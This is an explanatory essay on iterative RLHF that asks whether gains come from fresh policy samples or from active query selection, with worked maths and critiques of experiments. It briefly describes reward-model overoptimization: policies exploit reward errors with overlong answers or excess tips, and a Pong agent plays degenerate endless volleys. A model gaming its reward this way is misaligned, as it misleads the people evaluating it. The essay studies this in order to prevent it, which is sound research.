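# Fresh Samples or Chosen Queries: Where the Gains of Iterative RLHF Come From

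## How iterative preference training works

Iterative preference training is a repeated form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. It fine-tunes a language model on judgements about its own outputs. Developers sample responses from the model, an annotator compares them in pairs, and a training step makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. RLHF comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and developers now combine it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

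Iterative preference training usually yields a better model than a single pass over a fixed dataset. The gain has two possible sources: sampling responses from the current model and selecting informative comparisons. How much does each contribute, and which is worth the resources?

### One round on one prompt

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Before the first round it is the SFT policy, which can already answer questions but has not been trained on comparisons between responses. Sampling twice from the policy on the same prompt will normally give two different replies. Lambert's book gives two example replies to the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One briskly tells the user to rehearse, sleep and stop worrying, while the other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single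 practice run.

An annotator reads both responses and marks the second as better. The annotator may be a person, a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Human comparisons are expensive, so controlled experiments mostly simulate them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model to supply the labels and treated its scores as the truth. In either case, the result is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two responses and a label. The label carries at most one bit, so it doesn't record how much better the second response was, or why.

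Many such pairs are used to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. The policy then generates new responses, often to prompts that no annotator has seen. The reward model scores these responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The updated policy generates the responses for the next round of comparisons.

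In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write this loop out as an algorithm, which includes choices that a verbal description leaves out. In later rounds, the reward model can train on the newest pairs alone, on all pairs so far, or on a sample of constant size from every round. The policy can continue from where it stopped, restart from the SFT policy, or start from a blend of old weights. Two teams that both report "four iterations" may therefore have used rather different procedures.

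### From labels to scores

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being picked. If the supportive reply scores 1 point higher than the brisk one, the annotator should pick it about 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead raises that to about 95%.

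The preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

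Training the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other response, and $\phi$ is the model's parameters. A pair whose label the model already predicts correctly with near certainty hardly changes the parameters, which is much of the case for choosing comparisons carefully.

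### From scores to a new policy

The policy update trades reward against distance from a reference policy:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the SFT policy. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses that the trained policy generates. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere. For a sense of scale, Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$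 for the divergence from sampling $n$ responses and keeping the highest scorer, which comes to about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from its exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Turned round, the solution expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences, that awkward term cancels, and one can fit the policy to the labels directly:

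$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\}\big)\Big], \qquad g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the loss to minimise, $\mathbb{E}$ now averages over the set of preference pairs $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_\theta(y)$ is the log-probability of response $y$ under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. The other symbols keep their meaning. On the first step the policy equals the reference, so $g_\theta$ is zero for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the supportive reply $e^5$ (roughly 150) times as probable as it was and the brisk one less probable by the same factor. The two values of $g_\theta$ then differ by 10, multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, and the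 loss is 0.31. Each step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a stronger push on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

In the reward objective, $y$ is sampled from the current policy $\pi_\theta$, whereas DPO takes its pairs from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage of DPO, because it can train on another model's responses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out a drawback: the policy changes during training but the dataset does not, so the responses in the dataset become less like the policy's own. To address this, online DPO draws the pairs from the current policy, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it with the same loss as DPO.

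### Why one round runs out

A reward model is estimated from limited data, so it makes errors, and optimization pushes the policy toward responses that it scores too highly. Over-optimization is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, even past the point where length helps. The policy would then give the nervous speaker several pages of reassurance, because the reward model would keep scoring longer answers higher.

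*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes over-optimization in DPO-type methods as well, even though they don't train a separate reward model.

Because problems tend to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, researchers often treat KL divergence as a budget and compare methods at equal divergence. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing different kinds of optimizer this way, since reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labeled comparisons. Their derivation assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. An iterative loop breaks that assumption by design, because later pairs depend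 on earlier labels, so the rule probably describes a single round better than a sequence of rounds.

### Where someone chooses the data

Every round involves three decisions about data: which prompts to use, which model generates the responses, and which of the resulting pairs go to the annotator. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe a loop that includes all three. They fix a label budget, the total number of comparisons they will request, and divide it into batches. For each batch, they randomly draw more prompts than they can label and have the latest policy write two responses to each. They then rank the pairs with a scoring rule, send the top-ranked ones to the annotator, and train with DPO.

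The scoring rule is called an acquisition function, and it estimates how informative a label would be. It can score response pairs, as here, or prompts. In one variant, Muldrew and colleagues first rank the prompts by the policy's uncertainty and generate response pairs only for the top ones. The remaining decision is which model writes the responses. This choice determines freshness, which is how close the generating policy is to the policy now in training. The prompts and responses available for selection form the candidate pool, and the natural control for an acquisition function is random selection from the same pool.

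Researchers disagree about what makes a comparison informative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) lists the classic criteria as uncertainty, measured by entropy or margin, and diversity. Muldrew and colleagues partly depart from these criteria by favouring pairs that the policy ranks with the most confidence, reasoning that a confident mistake produces a large correction.

An algorithm can also select which responses to compare within a single prompt. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collect one comparison for every prompt. Their online algorithm samples sixteen responses to each prompt and sends two of them, picked at random, to a simulated annotator. Another version uses reward uncertainty to guide the choice of the two responses.

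### Two kinds of freshness

"Fresh data" can mean new labels or new samples, and the two have different prices.

Iterated RLHF, as Wolf and colleagues use the term, updates the reward model with new labels on the latest policy's outputs. Anthropic and Meta did this roughly weekly with human annotators. After one round, the policy produces text unlike the labeled text the reward model was trained on. A new batch of comparisons gives the reward model training data on the kind of text it now has to score.

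The policy can be updated on new samples even when the reward model that scores them is old. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. Its offline method trains the policy on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Its online method first trains a preference model on the same pairs, then uses that model to judge responses from the current policy. Both methods use the same loss function and neither requires buying new labels, but the online method needs more computation. If the preference model wrongly rewards length, more samples cannot correct the error and may lead the policy further into it.

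Many loops mix the two kinds of freshness. Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm obtains 64 new labels for each batch of 64 prompts, but its policy update also uses fresh pairs that only the reward model has scored. Some of these pairs come from another 64 prompts. In Guo and colleagues' online DPO, the two kinds coincide because a language model judges two responses from the current policy, and the policy trains on that same pair. Without a separate reward model, we cannot tell which kind of freshness produced a gain.

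### Offline, periodic, online and on-policy

Asghari and colleagues define offline, periodic and online training by which policy generates the responses for labelling. In offline training, a frozen policy, normally the SFT policy, generates all of them. In periodic training, the generating policy changes after a set number of batches. They change it every 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 comparisons, and retrain both models from their starting points each time. In online training, the policy changes after every batch, and the updated policy generates the responses for the next one.

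Other authors apply the same words to the samples in the policy update, and the usage collides.

| Procedure | Responses for labelling | Responses in the policy update | Authors' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO | SFT policy, once | the same pairs | offline |
| Asghari and colleagues, baseline | SFT policy, once | current policy | offline |
| Tang and colleagues, preference-model method | existing dataset | current policy | online |
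| Guo and colleagues | current policy, every step | the same pairs | online |
| Asghari and colleagues, online loop | current policy, every batch | current policy | online |

The baseline that Asghari and colleagues call offline and the method that Tang and colleagues call online both use old labels and new samples. A gain "over offline training" therefore means little unless one knows whether the labels, the samples, or both changed.

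Online training is on-policy only if every update uses responses from the current policy. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by the number of labelling phases, $F$, in $T$ training steps. Training is offline when $F = 1$, online when $F > 1$, and on-policy only when $F = T$. One of the paper's tasks runs for 625 steps, so with two phases, the policy just before the second phase is learning from responses generated about 300 updates earlier. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) accordingly calls iterative methods that collect data in batches only "partially online".

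Staleness can also mean that responses come from a policy ahead of the one learning from them. Muldrew and colleagues generate each new batch with their latest policy, then reset the weights to the initial model and retrain on everything collected so far. At the start of each retraining, the policy that produced the newest responses is well ahead of the model being trained.

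## How to separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of query selection

A factorial experiment can separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of query selection because it tests all four combinations of using or not using each. Each combination needs a full training run, and preferably several. If the experiment only shows that the full iterative loop wins, we can't tell how much each choice contributed.

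The generator is the policy that generates the candidate pool. A frozen generator is the SFT policy in every round, while a current generator is the latest policy. Active selection chooses queries with an acquisition function, and random selection is the control. The win rates below are invented, and each is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained policy's response to the SFT policy's.

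| | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator | 55 | 58 |
| Current generator | 66 | 67 |

### The credit depends on the order

From the top left cell, at 55, a team that adds active selection first gains 3 points, then 9 more when it refreshes the generator. A team that refreshes the generator first gains 11 points, and selection then adds only 1. Both teams finish at 67 and can report their steps honestly, but the first team's estimate of the gain from selection is three times the second's.

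Averaging over the two orders settles the accounts:

$$\text{freshness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(66-55)+(67-58)\big] = 10, \qquad \text{selection} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(58-55)+(67-66)\big] = 2$$

These shares, called Shapley values in game theory, add up to the full 12 points. The interaction is $67-66-58+55=-2$, so selection adds 2 points less with a current generator than with a frozen one. The two improvements partly substitute for each other, as they would if a fresh pool already contained many informative pairs.

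The averages are fine for attributing gains but a poor guide to how to spend a budget. By adding selection, a team that already samples from its current policy can gain 1 point and a team stuck with a fixed pool of responses can gain 3, so the average of 2 is wrong for both.

Differences this small are also hard to measure. If a judge compares 1,000 responses per cell, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The standard error is a little over 2 points for the difference between two cells and about 3 for the interaction, so an interaction of −2 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 1 point requires about 9,400 comparisons per cell, and this calculation excludes variation between training runs with different random seeds. Judging all four policies on the same prompts should help, since an unusually hard prompt then tends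 to affect every cell.

Win rates also bunch together as they approach 100%, which alone can produce a negative interaction. Converting them to log-odds, the scale of Bradley-Terry scores, is a quick way to check for this. In the invented example, selection adds 0.122 log-odds with the frozen generator and 0.045 with the current one, so the interaction is still negative on that scale.

### What the current generator generates

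The grid above varies only which responses are labelled. The samples for the policy update must therefore come from the same kind of source in all four cells, or the bottom row will mix the value of new labels with the value of new training samples. Varying that source too requires eight cells. Four cells are enough for online DPO without a reward model, but the freshness effect then includes the effects of both new labels and new samples.

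Random and active selection can also draw from the same pool in every round when the generator is frozen, but only in the first round when it is current, because different labels produce different policies, which then generate different responses. The 1 point that selection adds in the bottom row therefore includes its effect on every later pool. That is the right quantity for a developer deciding whether to use selection, but it doesn't measure how much more the model learns from one chosen label than from one random label. One can measure that by selecting both ways from a single pool and training the same checkpoint for one round on each set.

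Most language-model studies fill one row or column of the grid. Tang and colleagues change the generator without active selection, *Random Is Hard to Beat* changes selection with a current generator, and Asghari and colleagues use reward uncertainty to guide a loop that is already online.

### A small gain can be worth many labels

Win rate measures how good the policy becomes with a given number of labels, and label efficiency measures how many labels another method would need to match it. How many labels a given gain in win rate corresponds to depends on how steeply win rate rises as labels are added.

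Suppose each tenfold increase in labels adds 5 points. A method that gains $g$ points at a fixed budget then matches a baseline with $10^{g/5}$ times as many labels. A 5-point gain is equivalent to ten times the labels, a 3-point gain to about four times, and a 1-point gain to about 1.6 times. Even the single point that selection adds to fresh sampling in the invented example would let a team reach the same win rate with 37% fewer labels, which could matter a good deal if the team pays people for comparisons.

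The exponent also magnifies errors. With 1,000 comparisons per cell, the range within two standard errors of that 1 point is about −3.2 to +5.2 points, which converts to between 0.23 and 11 times the baseline's label efficiency. An experiment too small to show whether selection helps at all can therefore still produce a large efficiency multiple.

The multiple also changes along the curve unless both methods improve at the same rate. Asghari and colleagues report that their full algorithm matched offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000, a gain of more than tenfold. For the same algorithm, they extrapolate that 1 million labels would match 1 billion, a thousandfold gain. Where the baseline has stopped improving, extra labels won't close the gap and the multiple is meaningless. It is safer to plot win rate against labels for every cell and read the horizontal distance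 between the curves at a stated win rate.

### What to hold equal

*Random Is Hard to Beat* fixes the prompt pool, the starting policy, the way the current policy generates responses, and the labelling and optimization budgets. It then varies only the selection rule and the judge. That is a good template for one row. Across two rows there are more ways to go wrong:

- The number of candidates. Suppose the active arm samples 16 responses per prompt and the random arm samples 2. If the acquisition function favours extreme responses, the active arm trains on something close to the best of 16, and would gain even if its labels were no more informative. The random arm should draw its pairs from the same 16. The frozen generator should also write as many new candidates per round as the current one. Otherwise active selection uses up the good pairs in a small pool and freshness gets the credit.

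- Temperature, the setting that controls how varied the sampled responses are. A higher temperature in one arm gives an acquisition function more variety to choose from, so the gain from selection may really be a gain from hotter sampling. Equal temperatures don't guarantee equal variety either, since training can narrow a policy's outputs. Reporting how much the responses to a prompt differ in each cell would expose the problem.

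- The label budget. The count should include labels for a warm-up round, for fitting the model behind the acquisition function, and for pairs that the experimenter later discards. Leaving them out makes active selection look cheaper than it is. Equal counts can still hide unequal effort if the selected pairs take people longer to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) accordingly lists ease of answering among the qualities of a good query.

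- Prompts. An acquisition function that ranks prompts changes the mix of topics as well as the informativeness of the pairs. If it happens to favour the kind of prompt on the test set, a better match to the test will pass for better selection. The number of distinct prompts matters too: 1,000 labels on 1,000 prompts cover more ground than ten labels on each of 100.

- Pairs for the policy update, as against pairs for labelling. A reward model can score any number of extra pairs at no labelling cost. If the online arm trains on five such pairs for every labelled one and the offline arm on none, the experiment compares amounts of training. Both the number of update pairs and the number of gradient steps need to match.

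- The scoring model. A team working from a frozen pool can still label one batch, refit the model behind the acquisition function and rank the remaining pairs again. If the frozen arm makes all its choices at the start and the current arm ranks afresh every round, some of the apparent value of freshness belongs to better ranking.

- Tuning. The learning rate and the KL penalty that suit old data may not suit new data. Teams naturally tune the method they are proposing, and copying its settings into the other cells handicaps them. Each cell should get the same number of tuning trials.

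- The choice of checkpoint. Picking the best of ten checkpoints by their test scores rewards luck. If the ten are equally good and their errors are independent, with a standard error of 1.5 points, the best score will come out about 2.3 points too high on average. That is more than the whole interaction in the example. Taking the last checkpoint everywhere has its own bias, because a cell that over-optimizes early then gets a score from after its decline. A separate set of prompts for choosing checkpoints, used identically in all four cells, avoids both errors.

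Comparing an acquisition function with random selection can show that it helps, but not why. A function that ranks prompts by disagreement between judges may just be finding prompts on which the policy does badly, which would be easier to find by looking for low scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing this. Each arm contributes the same number of preference pairs per round, and one control arm matches the disagreement arm's distribution of initial scores but ignores how much the judges disagree. If the disagreement arm still outperforms this control, finding hard prompts can't be the whole explanation.

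The outcome measure also needs checking. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, some policies gained win rate while losing accuracy on standard benchmarks. A four-cell grid of win rates would correctly attribute such a gain but would not show the loss in accuracy.

### Removing one component at a time

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) contains the earliest ablation to vary both factors. It trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and on seven Atari games, including Pong and Breakout. The agents had no access to the true reward. An annotator compared clips one to two seconds long, and the rest of the loop was much the same as for language models with a separate reward model.

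The acquisition function chose queries by the disagreement among three reward models, each fitted to a different resample of the labels. The models predicted the winner in ten times as many pairs of clips as the annotator would see, and the annotator received the pairs on which their predictions varied most. This is an early, rather rough version of selection by reward uncertainty.

For the ablations, a program replaced the annotator and always preferred the clip with more true reward. The "random queries" version picked pairs uniformly, but the clips still came from the agent's current behaviour. The "no online queries" version collected all its labels at the start of training. Each robotics curve averages five runs with 700 labels, and each Atari curve averages three runs with 5,500 labels.

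Christiano and colleagues report the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. They highlight the poor performance of the version with early labels only. They attribute it to the agent visiting different situations as it improves, so that a reward model that has seen only early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. Maximising that part can produce bizarre results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Perhaps the early clips contained too few winning shots for the reward model to learn that winning a rally was good. Christiano and colleagues conclude that feedback generally has to arrive during training.

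They call their acquisition function a crude approximation and say that the ablations show it impairing performance in some tasks, but they don't name the tasks or explain the harm. They would have preferred to rank queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left that to future work. Redundancy may be one cause of the harm. The clips with the highest disagreement may all show the same odd behaviour, so the annotator answers nearly the same question many times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses diversity for that reason when an algorithm asks many queries.

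The ablation removes one component at a time from the full method, so it doesn't fill the grid. It has cells for the current generator with active selection, the current generator with random selection, and early labels, but no separate cell for early labels with random selection. In the invented example, the same procedure would show a loss of 1 point from removing selection and 9 from removing freshness. These losses add up to 10 of the 12 points, and without the fourth cell nobody would know that 2 were missing.

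Even the frozen cell is hard to classify as active or random selection. If the three reward models must rank clips before they have learned from any labels, their disagreement reflects little more than their random starting weights, and active selection is close to random. The "no ensemble" version of the ablation has a different confound. It also picks queries at random, because a single reward model provides no disagreement to measure. Only a comparison with the "random queries" version isolates the benefit of averaging several reward models.

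The label budgets were nearly equal. On Atari, the version with early labels had 5,000 instead of 5,500, a 9% shortfall that can hardly explain an agent that never tries to score. The quality of the frozen generator limits the comparison more. Christiano and colleagues took clips at the start of training from an untrained policy with random weights. An SFT policy already writes sensible answers, so labels on its outputs should stay useful for longer. On the robotics tasks, even the full method gathered its first quarter of comparisons from the same untrained policy, so its samples weren't all fresh.

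This experiment varies only how fresh the reward model's labels are. In every version, the agent learns from its own current behaviour. The poor result for early labels therefore supports collecting new labels as the policy changes, but the experiment does not test whether fresh training samples help when the reward model is old.

### When selection picks obsolete behaviour

In 2017 the clips came from the agent's ongoing play. Many later control algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer, learn from it repeatedly, and also draw their queries from it, so the candidate pool contains behaviour from many past policies.

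In preference-based reinforcement learning, elaborate acquisition functions often beat random selection only marginally, even though each query they choose looks informative. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this happens because the labels improve the reward model in states the policy no longer visits. They call the problem query-policy misalignment.

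Hu and colleagues' simplest test is a navigation task on a flat square. The agent starts near one corner and tries to reach a goal at (10, 10) in steps of at most one unit in each direction. A program compares five-step segments by their distance from the goal, and the agent gets only eight labels. They trained the agent with PEBBLE, a preference-learning algorithm that uses a replay buffer, under three selection rules. One drew segments uniformly from the buffer, and another picked the segments on which the reward models disagreed most. The rule they propose, policy-aligned selection, took segments from the agent's most recent behaviour. The first query was random in every case.

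They then plotted the chosen segments against the places the current policy was visiting. Segments chosen uniformly or by disagreement typically fell outside that region, while recent segments fell inside it. The agent that learned from recent segments did significantly better.

The three rules correspond to three cells of the grid, if an old pool counts as frozen: old pool with random selection, old pool with active selection, and current pool with random selection. Christiano and colleagues used the fourth combination, a current pool with disagreement ranking. The two papers together cover all four cells, but they use different tasks and algorithms, so their results can't be combined to show how much of the gain comes from each factor.

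Hu and colleagues repeated the test on three simulated walking and running tasks with 100 labels each. They measured misalignment by calculating how probable the queried behaviour was under the current policy. This probability was low for PEBBLE's queries. Policy-aligned selection raised it substantially, and the agents performed much better. The researchers conclude that misalignment is the key cause of wasted feedback.

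The comparison isn't clean enough to support that conclusion. PEBBLE normally ranks queries by disagreement, whereas policy-aligned selection, as described elsewhere in the paper, picks at random from the last few trajectories. Switching from one to the other therefore appears to change the age of the pool and turn off active selection at the same time. In the invented grid, this is the diagonal step from 58 to 66, and the 8-point gain matches neither estimate of the effect of freshness.

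Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the pool's age. Hu and colleagues' method normally draws every query from recent behaviour. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer instead, performance declined. They also varied the number of recent trajectories in the pool. On one running task, a pool of 50 brought no improvement, but a very small pool could also perform poorly, and they suggest that its segments were too similar to be informative. A pool of ten worked well on most tasks, so the best pool was recent but not limited to the very latest trajectories.

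The main scores come from the full method, which makes two more changes. It updates the agent more often on recent experience, and it cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs for training the reward model, so methods given the same number of labels no longer train on the same number of pairs. On a walking task with 100 labels, the full method scored 803 and PEBBLE scored 389, while an agent with the true reward scored 949. With 60 labels, the full method scored 672, more than PEBBLE scored with 150 (571). This implies that PEBBLE needs at least 2.5 times as many labels to reach the same score.

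The same calculation doesn't work on a running task. PEBBLE scored 521 with 100 labels and 499 with 140, and that curve is too flat to extrapolate to the full method's 653. On the robotic-arm tasks, the full method's advantage was small compared with the spread of the results. It opened a drawer in 65% of attempts and PEBBLE in 58%, with standard deviations above 40 percentage points.

A short derivation shows why errors on current behaviour matter most. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error over the situations and actions that the current policy visits, and let $\alpha$ be the average error in estimating long-run reward from that reward model. Hu and colleagues bound the total error in the agent's estimates of long-run true reward by

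$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on each later step relative to the one before. At $\gamma = 0.99$, their setting, an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 1. The reward model's errors elsewhere don't enter the bound at all, so a label that corrects them leaves it unchanged. They offer it as intuition and make no claim that it is tight.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise calls queries wasteful if they improve the reward model in regions the current policy may never visit, but also finds that uncertainty-based criteria often seem to beat random selection. Both can be true if disagreement is a useful signal when the pool is relevant to the current policy but misleading across an old buffer.

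Misalignment can't explain every failure of disagreement ranking. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment doesn't arise in algorithms that query only current behaviour, and they count the 2017 method among these. Disagreement ranking still hurt performance on some tasks with that method, so it must also fail for at least one other reason.

Later control studies do not settle how large the selection effect is. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) drew queries on a simulated running task from a buffer filled before the main training, which resembles a frozen generator. It compared uniform selection with an uncertainty ranking over ten times as many candidates. At a fixed label budget and over five seeds, the ranking gave a consistent but modest gain, smaller than the gain from showing annotators longer clips. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines a preference for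 current behaviour with an uncertainty measure and a diversity filter. It reports better results than earlier methods on the same query budget, but this main result again does not separate the effect of freshness from that of selection.

All of these experiments use control tasks, not language models. A robot that has learned to walk may never again fall over in the way it did at first, whereas a language model after a round of preference training still gives many of its earlier answers some probability. Old and current behaviour therefore probably differ less in language models, and querying old behaviour probably does less harm. If every candidate comes from the latest policy, selecting by disagreement cannot pick obsolete responses. The risk returns when a team reduces sampling by keeping unlabelled candidates from earlier rounds. Hu and colleagues' check is easy to apply in that case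 because a language model assigns a probability to any response. The team can compare the average log-probability per token of the selected responses with that of fresh samples, both under the current policy. If the selected responses are much less probable, the acquisition function is probably wasting labels on text that the policy no longer produces.

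## What new human labels on the latest model's outputs add

We can't learn from the control experiments how much a developer gains by paying people to label a language model's newest outputs. Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI tested this by comparing equal numbers of newer and older labels. Meta collected far more labels, but changed too many other things to isolate the effect of freshness.

### Anthropic's equal-size comparison

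Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. The helpfulness labels came in three tranches:

| Tranche | Comparisons | Where the replies came from |
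|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | the starting policy |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | the starting policy, usually the best of 16 samples according to a reward model trained on the base tranche |
| Online | 22,000 | policies trained with reinforcement learning, replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks |

At each update, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. The team often gave the crowdworkers several policies at once, partly to keep the data varied.

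Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online model to one trained without the online data, but the online model also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The extra data probably made little difference, because on the curve that Bai and colleagues fit to their helpfulness labels, 20% more comparisons add at most 0.3 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy. The settings are a more serious confound, since the online run reused each sample four times during policy training and its reward model had a context window twice as long.

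Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies. One learned from the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other from the same total number, with about 15,000 from each tranche. Each policy had its own reward model, and all the settings were the same. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Bai and colleagues plot the gap but don't state its size.

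This rules out dataset size and training settings as the whole explanation. The contribution of refreshing the policy is less clear, because only a third of the mixture came from updated policies. Another third came from the starting policy through rejection sampling, which needs a reward model but no new policy. The team had enough labels for two more runs that would have helped, one on 22,000 base and 22,000 rejection-sampling comparisons and the other on 22,000 base and 22,000 online comparisons.

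The training prompts also differed. Each policy was trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons, plus some that a language model had written. In a conversation, the prompt includes the assistant's earlier replies, so the mixture policy was trained on dialogues that included replies from better models. Crowdworkers then tested it in similar dialogues, which could have helped it even if its reward model was no better. Bai and colleagues found that the difference between the held-out prompts and the crowdworkers' actual conversations caused a significant part of their reward model's overestimate of the online policy's ratings.

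Bai and colleagues also warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed over time and that its quality probably improved, which would make later labels better regardless of which model wrote the replies.

The team also discarded any comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. If better policies write replies that are harder to tell apart, more of their comparisons were discarded, and 15,000 usable online labels took more human judgements than 15,000 base labels.

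The experiment is good evidence that labels on better replies help more than the same number of labels on the starting policy's ordinary replies, but weaker evidence that the better replies have to come from an updated policy.

### Ranking two good answers

Suppose the SFT policy gives the nervous speaker between zero and three practical tips, and the annotator tends to prefer the answer with more. A reward model that gives one point per tip predicts these labels well. But the annotator's true score rises by one point per tip only up to four, then falls by one point for each further tip, because a long list is hard to follow the night before a talk. More labels on the SFT policy's answers would never reveal this decline, because those answers contain at most three tips.

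After a round of training, the policy writes one answer with four tips and another with six. Their true scores are 4 and 2, both higher than the score of an early answer with one tip, but the reward model scores them 4 and 6. It therefore gives the six-tip answer an 88% chance of winning, when the true chance is 12%, and the next policy update pushes toward even more tips.

A label on this pair is unusually useful. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient on the difference between two scores is as large as the probability that the reward model gave to the losing answer. That is 0.88 if the annotator picks the four-tip answer, but only 0.27 if the annotator picks two tips over one in an early pair. Even random selection will find many pairs like this once the policy regularly writes more than four tips. Refreshing the policy then provides part of the benefit that an acquisition function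 would provide on an older pool.

Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of online comparisons. This decline can't show whether a reward model fails in this way when its labels are old, because theirs had already trained on all three tranches.

The decline needn't reflect any error in the reward model. Two good answers are often close in quality, and even a perfect reward model can't reliably predict which one an annotator will choose. Under Bradley-Terry, its accuracy would be 74% if the true scores differed by 1.05 and 67% if they differed by 0.71. Bai and colleagues list closer scores as one reason accuracy falls on high-quality pairs. They also suggest that judging sophisticated answers takes more capability and that the training data contains few such answers. New labels directly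 fix only the shortage of sophisticated answers in the training data.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested reward models on text unlike their training data. Accuracy fell with unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses, and the models were more sensitive to the change in responses. This supports the proposed mechanism, since a policy update changes the responses, but accuracy could fall much less after one round of RLHF than under a deliberate shift.

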